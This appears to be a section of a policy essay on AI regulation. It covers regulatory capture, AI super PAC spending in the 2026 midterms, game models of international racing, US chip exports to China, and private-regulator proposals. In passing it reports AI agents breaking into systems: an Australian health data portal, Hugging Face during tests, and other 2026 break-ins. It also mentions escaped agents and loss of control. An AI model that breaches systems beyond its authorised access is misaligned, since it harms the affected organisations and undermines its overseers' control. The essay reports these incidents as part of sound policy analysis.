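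Olson's theory predicts this sort of imbalance. But a count of lobbyists groups all companies together, even when two developers are arguing for opposite amendments. Companies' public positions are not a reliable guide either. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government and the industry it oversees. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, was known as a critic of the technology industry. He later became a shareholder in the French developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. In the United States, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer took a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

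Birhane and colleagues found ten cases in their articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, officials kept a stake in a company while in office. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to matter more once there were rules, because a company whose survival depended on one line of a regulation would pay well to hire the person who wrote it.

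In Laffont and Tirole's model, an official may go easy on a company he hopes to join, even without an explicit bargain. But governments need people who understand AI, and many of those people have worked for developers or will want to. Companies have paid for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer who made the comparison with the military says that extra technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that the companies have bought influence, or that people who understand the technology write better laws.

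One way to separate the two would be to check whether officials who later joined a developer had treated it more leniently than their colleagues did. That requires a record of enforcement decisions, which hardly exists yet for frontier AI.

### The money in the 2026 elections

American law lets super PACs, which are political action committees that don't give money directly to candidates, spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterm elections.

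Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single national approach. Scripps News reports that it received $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its main organisation, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit, which published them before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

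| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Money spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote the state's AI safety law and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes Leading the Future advertisements that attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency, rather than over the law. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

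Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him, which means his defeat was not a clear victory for industry money. He might have lost anyway, or he might have won if neither group had taken part, so this race alone can't settle the question.

The overall results are also hard to interpret. Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were already safe. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The most surprising loss was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee had spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

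Both networks largely stayed out of close contests in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. Exit polls confirmed that voters had become hostile to AI by then, so the industry's support might have hurt a candidate more than its advertising helped.

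Winning candidates do not always do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he later came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails.

Election money can also influence legislators who fear becoming targets. A group with $50 million can pay for only about six campaigns as large as the one against Bores, but hundreds of legislators may worry about being among the six. The model for this is Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency. A lobbyist for AI safety told reporters in February 2026 that members of both parties were scared of a repeat.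 Spending records will not show which bills legislators drop for that reason.

The threat weakened somewhat during the year. Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Another major donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Brown returned to the Senate in November after a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centres.

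Outsiders cannot see all of the money. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke federal disclosure rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group also has a non-profit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors. The article says that the campaign for tougher rules has a transparency problem too. Carpenter's test requires proof of the industry's intentions, which this secrecy makes harder to obtain.

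### Can support for regulation be capture too?

People from leading AI developers funded both sides in the midterms, so the contest was not simply the industry against the public. Brockman gave his own money, and Anthropic gave company money. Stigler would have been at least as suspicious of Anthropic, which asked for rules, as of Brockman.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a typical alliance between Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. Anthropic could have either group's motive, or both. One interviewee in the study by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would add little to their costs, while their competitors would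 have to catch up.

A rule can still benefit society when a company supports it for selfish reasons. Suppose a safety rule prevents $500 million of harm a year and costs developers $100 million a year. It also drives out two small companies, which costs customers another $150 million a year. Society gains $250 million a year, even if the largest developer supported the rule only to get rid of its rivals.

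Now suppose that an exemption for the two small companies would have kept them in business and allowed only $20 million of extra harm. If the largest developer persuaded the legislature to drop the exemption, society would lose $130 million a year. This would be weak capture, because the public would still be better off than without any rule. It is therefore useful to ask whether Anthropic shapes the details of the rules in its own favour, which we cannot tell from its donations alone.

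Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah who has proposed a law on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Such a law would do little to protect Anthropic from a small competitor unless it also covered small models. The suspicion of capture would be much weaker if Public First supported a rule that the public needed and that cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

Anthropic's money may also affect the advocates themselves. Wei and colleagues use the term indirect capture for influence over people who advise policymakers, such as academics and think tanks. A group that gets half its income from one developer has a reason to avoid proposals that developer dislikes, even if all its staff are sincere and nobody orders them to avoid those proposals.

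### Capture as an argument against regulation

Opponents of AI regulation have a strong argument that the largest developers would take over a powerful AI agency. The more power an agency has, the more a company gains by controlling it. The danger is greater with AI because the companies understand the technology better than officials do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to regulatory capture, a less visible and longer-lasting danger.

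But accusations of capture can also serve a company's interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some of them are sincere, citing Andreessen among others. He and his firm warned about capture in 2023 and later helped fund Leading the Future. If that network persuaded Congress to block rules the public needed, that would itself be corrosive capture.

Wei and colleagues also cite research on Boston, where complaints that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped to justify deregulating the trade, which suited newer companies such as Uber. An accusation of capture can be true even when it is convenient for the accuser, so it is better to judge it by the evidence.

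The argument also goes too far if it treats the absence of rules as neutral, because companies can lobby to prevent an agency from existing as well as to control one. A federal bill can be stopped at many stages, so blocking one usually takes less influence than passing one. The risk of capture is a good reason to reject a badly protected agency, but someone who wants no agency at all must also explain what would stop developers from influencing that choice.

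Laffont and Tirole's model supports protecting against capture with simple rules that leave officials less discretion, although such rules cause some waste. Public money for independent research would reduce the dependence on industry that did so much damage with leaded petrol. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and stricter ethics rules for officials who leave. These two recommendations partly conflict, because an AI expert may refuse a government job that would bar him from returning to the industry for several years. A government could pay him more to compensate, but voters would have to accept salaries closer to those of the developers he was inspecting.

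## Does rivalry between states stop them from correcting the harm?

A government with honest officials, attentive voters and plenty of experts could still regulate AI too little. It answers to the people of one country, but much of the harm may fall on people elsewhere. Strict rules may also drive developers abroad, and officials may value a lead in AI as a source of military power. Weighing these factors, a government that served its own citizens perfectly would allow more danger than people across the world would choose together.

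### Harm on the other side of a border

In 2026 Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australians have no vote on the American laws that govern OpenAI.

In the earlier example of a firm facing a $1 trillion accident, the firm would choose to spend $230 million on safety, while the right amount was $691 million, which left a risk of 0.01%. Suppose Americans, including the firm, would bear only $40 billion of the loss, or 4%, which is roughly their share of the world's population. A US government that counted only American losses would make the firm spend $369 million and accept a risk of 0.25%. That would be much better than no rule, but the risk would still be 25 times as high as it should be. A smaller country that hosted the same firm would have even less reason to be strict.

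### Rules that firms can escape

Countries also compete for AI firms. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reports that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the requirements for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act because they feared for their competitiveness. Britain's government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Many poorer countries would rather secure access to AI than write rules for it.

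How easily a firm can escape a rule depends on what the rule covers. If a developer earns $5 billion a year in Europe and a European product rule costs it $1 billion a year, it will comply no matter where it is based. The EU has set global standards for other industries this way, though Chatham House finds that it has not yet done so for AI.

Control over a market gives a government much less power over what happens before a sale. The break-ins of 2026 took place during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and only the country where a developer works can easily inspect such tests. A developer's threat to move abroad is therefore more serious when the danger arises inside the laboratory.

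### A game between two countries

A simple game puts these incentives together. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars. Countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for their developers:

- Strict rules cost a country 30.
- They prevent 20 of harm at home and 20 of harm in the other country.
- If only one country is strict, it loses firms and military advantage worth 10 to the other.

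Each cell of the table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 10, 10 | −20, 30 |
| A is lax | 30, −20 | 0, 0 |

If state B has strict rules, state A gets 10 with strict rules and 30 with lax ones. If B has lax rules, A loses 20 with strict rules and gets nothing with lax ones. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both choose lax rules and get nothing, although each would have got 10 if both had been strict.

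Firms that move abroad make the problem worse but do not cause it. Even if no firm or advantage could move, A would still be 10 worse off by being strict alone, because it would give up 30 to avoid a loss of 20.

Now suppose that lax rules in either country also create a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each country $600 billion. Unless both countries have strict rules, each expects to lose another $30 billion.

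| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 10, 10 | −50, 0 |
| A is lax | 0, −50 | −30, −30 |

If B is strict, A now does better by being strict too, so neither country has a reason to abandon restraint. This holds whenever the expected loss from the catastrophe is more than 20, the gain from being lax while the other country is strict. Tan reports a similar result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND. In their model, safe development can be stable if the harm from AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of being first.

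But if A expects B to be lax, A still prefers to be lax too. The catastrophe lowers both of A's possible results by 30, so it doesn't affect A's choice, and neither would a loss of 3,000. Tan makes this argument about races that have already begun, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. He thinks the RAND result describes the choice countries face before a race begins.

The cancellation assumes that a second reckless country adds no danger. But two AI projects, each with an independent 5% chance of disaster, would together run a risk of almost 10%. If both countries were lax, each would then expect to lose nearly 60 from the catastrophe, and A would do better to be strict alone, with a payoff of −50, than to be lax as well.

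A government can act only on its own estimate of the danger. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, its expected loss is only 6, so the first table still applies to it.

### The argument over racing China

President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to hack computers.

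Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed case in 2024. He feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could let a dictatorship rule permanently. He also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, while a country level with its rival has no time to spare. Models of racing firms likewise suggest that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Aschenbrenner thought that Washington, once ahead, could use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

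Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the United States might lose the race it had started. A race could also lead to war. Neither side can measure the other's AI the way it can count missiles, so both might expect to win, and a government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might strike first. Conflict could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. Finally, a race would leave less time and money for safety research, and people could lose control of AI.

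They also question whether the leader would use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the US government would want to, but in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would have the right goals. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

The two sides differ most over whether China will race whatever the United States does. If it will, the right-hand column of the second table applies, and being lax is America's better reply. If China's choice depends on America's, an American race could provoke the Chinese race that its supporters fear. The assumption about China can matter more than the size of the danger, since someone sure that China will race can take the risk of catastrophe very seriously and still want the United States to race.

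Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chatham House, however, describes an intense contest for supremacy and cites a forecast that Chinese investment in AI would grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion. That investment shows that China wants advanced AI, but much of it could be for AI in factories and phones. China could also have a secret programme, so neither source establishes whether it is racing to superintelligence.

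### Selling chips to the rival

If the US lead over China in AI is too valuable to risk for the sake of safety, the US should also not sell China the technology behind that lead. Chip exports are a good test of how consistently Washington applies this argument, because training advanced models takes enormous computing power and American companies design the best chips.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the restrictions, but it reversed that decision in July. Hawkins reported in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (2025) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip" in talks with China, which had rare-earth minerals that the United States wanted.

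In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. The Commerce Department would no longer presume that it should refuse a licence, and would judge each application separately. The main conditions were:

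- Shipments to China could not exceed half of the quantity shipped to American customers, or reduce the production capacity available to them.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, such as screening their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

None of these conditions required a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

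Between December and May, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China and the department approved about 879,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, though the Pentagon classes both as Chinese military companies. Lau and colleagues point out that the sellers had not shipped any of these chips by May. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending October 25, then announced in November that it had stopped. China had also restricted imports to encourage its companies to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

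Defenders of chip sales to China also appeal to rivalry. Huang argues that export controls push China to develop alternatives, and that the United States leads when the world builds on American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. The administration says the chips it allows are generations behind the latest, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). But China's import limits weaken Huang's argument, because a country determined to use its own chips will not come to depend on American ones.

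The administration has kept some limits and added others. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that it did not approve Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips. On November 16 the administration acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. Its new rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but exempts companies with American headquarters. The same week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

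Many in Congress want stricter limits on chip exports. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

For Rendall and colleagues, the H200 decision suggests that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Nvidia's lobbying may explain the decision, as the theory of capture would predict, but so may the wish for a trade truce. In either case, the administration was willing to give up some of its lead for sales or minerals, so it could also give up some for safety. Rivalry alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a safety rule. Opponents have to show that the particular rule would reduce the lead by more than the added safety justifies.

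### What worked for the ozone layer

States have sometimes escaped the trap in the first table. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Any country could have left the effort to others and still been protected, yet every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The economist Scott Barrett explained the treaty's success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

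Barrett gives much of the credit to trade restrictions. Members agreed not to trade CFCs, or certain products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. A manufacturer that moved to a non-member could not sell these goods back to members, so it gained little by moving.

In the first table, suppose that a strict country cuts off trade with a lax one, which loses 25 as a result. If B is strict, A now gets 5 by being lax and 10 by being strict, so when both are strict, neither gains by becoming lax. But a country that expects the other to be lax will still be lax, so such a treaty needs enough members at the start. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it. Its threat to cut off trade with countries outside the treaty was believable because doing so also protected members' industries from competitors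 there.

Cheap substitutes changed the incentives even more. Barrett cites official American estimates that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. Acting alone would have brought it about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. In the first table, if the cost of strict rules falls from 30 to 5, each country does best by being strict whatever the other does. DuPont and other large CFC producers could also sell the substitutes, and from 1990 rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

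AI shares some of these conditions.

| What helped the Montreal Protocol | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Goods that members could refuse to trade | Partly: a few companies make the best chips, but anyone can send a model abroad as a file |
| Cheap substitutes | Not yet: nobody has shown that a much safer model can do the same work for little extra cost |
| Large gains from acting alone | Possibly, if each additional project adds its own danger |
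| Compliance that others could check | Partly: large data centres are hard to hide, but the work inside them is not |
| Little military value | No |

Control over chip sales is the closest AI equivalent to the protocol's trade restrictions. The United States could sell chips only to buyers that accept safety tests, if it required the same tests of its own developers. That power may not last, because China is building its own chips. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

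### Where the talks with China stand

In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House gave no date for the channel to open and left unclear which incidents would trigger it and what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

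On November 10, Bessent said both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments had planned a round of the new talks for November, but AsiaOne's account of his remarks doesn't mention a formal round or an opening date for the channel.

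Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. In the first table, these notifications would not produce restraint, because each country prefers lax rules even when it knows exactly what the other is doing. In the second, a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too, so information could help. But a country would learn little from a warning about an escaped agent about how fast its rival is developing AI.

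Chatham House considers binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" at present. The United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its industry when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Chatham House says serious progress may come only after a crisis, as nuclear safety obligations followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which resembles the planned incident channel. Chatham House also warns that rules written in a crisis may be bad unless governments prepare for them beforehand.

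The Montreal Protocol fits this account less well. The hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, reported in 1985, had alarmed the public, but scientists were still arguing about its cause when governments signed, and the worst harm was decades away. Governments could act early partly because acting was cheap. Research that made safe AI cheaper to build might therefore help an agreement more than another summit would, because a country that loses little by being careful has less need to trust its rival.

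## Can government intervention make the risk worse?

A government that overcomes inattentive voters, industry lobbying and foreign rivalry may still pass a bad law. Many bad laws only waste money, but sceptics of AI regulation argue that a rule meant to reduce AI risk can increase it, for example by keeping careful newcomers out of the market or by leading people to believe that an unsafe model is safe.

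### The case for doing less

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes a pattern, from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. He argues that such laws protect established companies and discourage experiments. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, and changing a regulation now takes so many steps that agencies issue informal guidance instead. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as the law of fraud, contracts and injuries, which courts can apply to a new technology without a new statute.

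Existing law works best for AI harms that resemble old ones. A court can treat a fraud committed with AI like any other fraud. But courts mostly act after the harm is done, and no developer could pay for the largest harms.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Bruce Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI safety, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. R Street accepts that many campaigners are sincere, and its argument does not need a conspiracy:

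- Campaigners convince legislators that a danger is urgent, so legislators look mainly at ways to control it.
- Legislators need technical help to write the controls, and they get it from large companies that already employ lobbyists.
- Those companies shape the definitions so that most of the cost falls on smaller rivals.
- Politicians risk little by voting for the result, because it looks like a safety measure.

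The people who would lose most from a rule that keeps new companies out may not have founded theirs yet, so they have no lobbyists. R Street also sees a motive for large developers to seek such a rule, since they face strong competition and would gain a lot from limiting it. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind.

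R Street explains how a bad rule could pass, but it names no AI law that has driven out a smaller competitor. Even Dean Ball, also a critic of central regulation, observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers to smaller competitors in recent decades.

### Ball's argument against a central regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that advanced AI needs new safeguards and that developers should bear some of the harm they cause. He objects to giving the job to a single government agency.

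Ball worries less about AI companies capturing the agency than about other interest groups doing so. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many other groups with political influence. An agency with power over every frontier model would give all of them one place to lobby. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such disputes openly. An agency that spent its time on them would also have less time to address the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

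His other objections are practical. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, but an AI regulator would probably have to use AI itself. Congress also underfunds agencies whose work it supports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip export limits, has had support from both parties but works with outdated computer systems and too little money. Developers need to share sensitive safety information without breaking competition law, and they might share it more willingly through a neutral private body than through an agency that could use it against them.

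The funding example also counts against Ball's plan, which needs a government commission to supervise private regulators. A Congress that underfunds an agency could underfund the commission too, although the commission would need fewer staff. Ball concedes that the American and British AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, managed to hire capable experts.

### Paperwork that small firms cannot afford

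A rule that costs every company the same amount takes a larger share of a small company's income. Ball's examples are Colorado's 2024 AI law and Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires an assessment of a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. He argues that such rules add paperwork to companies' existing legal duties without settling what responsible use of AI looks like.

Paperwork adds risk when it takes staff away from testing, or when companies redesign products to avoid it. Carvão and colleagues warn that companies may get around a badly designed rule in ways that leave the danger in place and make it harder to see. The loss of small firms has a less clear effect on risk. In most models of AI races, fewer frontier developers means less danger, so a rule that kept newcomers out could slow the race but also concentrate power in the remaining companies.

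The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, but size is a poor guide to danger because a company with 20 employees could release a dangerous model. An exemption also discourages growth. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and applies to companies with revenue above $100 million. If a new product would add $2 million in profit but push a company's revenue over that threshold, the company would do better to drop the product or put it in a separate company. Phasing in the duties as revenue rises would reduce this problem but make the law more complicated.

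### Certificates that protect the firm

A safety certificate can do harm if it protects a developer from lawsuits without making its models safe. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a 2025 version of a California bill would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an approved private body had certified its model. A later version would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill.

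In the earlier example of a $1 trillion accident, a strictly liable firm with $100 billion to lose spends $461 million on safety, which leaves a risk of 0.1%. Suppose a certificate shields the firm from liability, so that an accident would cost it only $10 billion in lost business and repairs. The effect on risk depends on how much safety spending the certificate requires.

| Safety spending the certificate requires | Does the firm want the certificate? | Remaining risk |
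|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Yes | 0.5% |
| $550 million | Yes, narrowly | 0.04% |
| $691 million | No | 0.1% |

Without the certificate, the firm's safety spending and expected losses total $561 million. A certificate that requires $300 million in safety spending lowers the total to $350 million, so the firm takes it and the risk becomes five times as high. The certificate improves safety only if it requires between $461 million and about $557 million. If it requires more, the firm declines it and prefers to risk liability in court. Whenever the firm takes the certificate, victims lose their right to compensation.

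Keeping developers liable after certification avoids this, but it also takes away their main reason to volunteer for certification. Ball suggests some compromises, such as protecting developers only against claims for incidents that do less than $500 million of property damage. But courts can make developers pay for harms of that size more easily than for catastrophes, so his limit would remove liability for the incidents where it works best.

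### Thresholds that go out of date

Many AI rules apply only to models above a technical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Ball points out that many thresholds written before 2024 would have missed the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, even though they were among the most capable in the world. Developers had found a way to improve a model greatly with reinforcement learning after its initial training.

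Ball also estimates that the cost of any given AI capability falls about tenfold within a year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million next year and $1 million the year after. A threshold of $100 million in training costs would catch the first model with that ability but miss later, cheaper ones. The same threshold can also become too broad as typical models grow, covering ordinary products from small companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

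Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models. The rules would then cover a company's security and research practices as well as everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. This approach would last longer than a technical threshold, but someone would have to decide which companies count, and a newcomer could build a dangerous model before being added to the list. Officials would also have more discretion, which increases the risk of regulatory capture.

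An expiry date would force legislators to revisit a threshold, but it would also give opponents a chance to end a good rule by blocking its renewal. Under the US Senate's 60-vote rule, blocking a renewal is much easier than passing a repeal.

### Public money that speeds the race

Governments can speed up a race by funding it, and one government's restrictions can prompt another to spend more. Ball writes that after the United States began limiting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, China appears to have redoubled its investment in making its own. But he thinks the limits have worked reasonably well so far and have held back Chinese AI.

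Domestic government spending can also raise the reward for leading. Carvão and colleagues note that public funding and purchasing often shape a technology long before it is commercially viable. In Gan's model, a developer accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. If government contracts raised the leader's prize from 50% to 60% of the industry's value, the delay would have to cut the hazard by about 9.8 points.

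A government can attach safety conditions to its support. Ball favours a proposal to grant faster federal permits for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. This would make AI models harder to steal, but it would also help developers train more powerful models sooner. A government could instead divide its contracts among all developers that meet a safety standard. That would make coming first less valuable, but the government would sometimes have to buy a system that is weaker than the best available.

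### Licensed regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" to try to avoid the faults of both markets and government agencies. The government would set a target, such as a maximum number of serious incidents, and license several private regulators to meet it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition should encourage the regulators to find cheaper and better ways to detect danger.

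Ball's version is voluntary:

- A government commission licenses private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
- A developer can choose one of them, which publishes its standards and audits the developer every year.
- A certified developer is safe from injury and damage lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
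- If the commission finds that a regulator has been negligent, it can revoke its licence, and all of that regulator's clients then lose their protection.

The liability protection in Ball's plan would not cover harm that a model does while the developer itself is using it. OpenAI, for example, would still have been liable when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because telephones have too many uses for the company to answer for all of them. But an AI developer can often detect and refuse a suspicious request, which weakens the comparison. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility.

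The threat to revoke a regulator's licence is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator, since one client's disaster could leave the others without protection from lawsuits. But the threat may be too severe to be believable. If one regulator had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, however careful two of them had been. The developers would know that a commission might hesitate to do that.

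### What makes a private regulator careful

*Both eyes open* models how a government should pay such regulators. Each regulator can invest in good inspections or save the money. A careful regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one has no chance. Before any government payment, the careful regulator earns 1 unit less. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safe to be.

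The model compares two ways for the government to pay the regulator. Under a "bounty", the government pays 1.2 when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays 1.2 whether or not there is unsafe behaviour to catch, but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed any. The table gives the regulator's earnings when companies behave safely only under a careful regulator.

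| | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a careful regulator frightens companies into good behaviour and then has nobody to catch. It loses money and cuts its inspections, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator makes a small profit, while a careless one has to return its payment. The general condition is

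g > c / (1 − q²),

where g is the payment, c is the extra cost of careful inspection, and q is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. If q is zero, the payment only has to exceed the cost of care. If q is 0.5, it has to be at least a third higher than that.

Vigilant incentives do not work perfectly even in the model. If companies behave safely whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. Regulators therefore grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return.

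A government regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour than a private regulator with the same ability to detect danger, because in the model the government regulator never stops trying. But it also slows companies down when the risk is too small to justify the delay. *Both eyes open* favours private regulators mainly for that reason. It also finds that excessive regulation is no longer an important concern when harm to outsiders is large, for example 20% of the benefit of having new AI sooner. The advantage of private regulators is therefore weakest for the most dangerous systems.

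The vigilant incentive depends on the government finding out what the regulators missed. If the government discovered only one failure in ten, a careless regulator would keep its payment 90% of the time. The payment would then have to be more than ten times the cost of careful inspection, unless the government could also impose heavy fines. Private regulators can therefore reduce the expertise a government needs, but they cannot eliminate the need for it.

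Sceptics and supporters of private regulation both cite credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. R Street presents them as a good model, because an agency whose judgments prove unreliable should lose credibility and customers. *Both eyes open* cites them as a warning that regulators may overlook new risks and give "a false impression of safety". Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, the sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies for ratings, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed.

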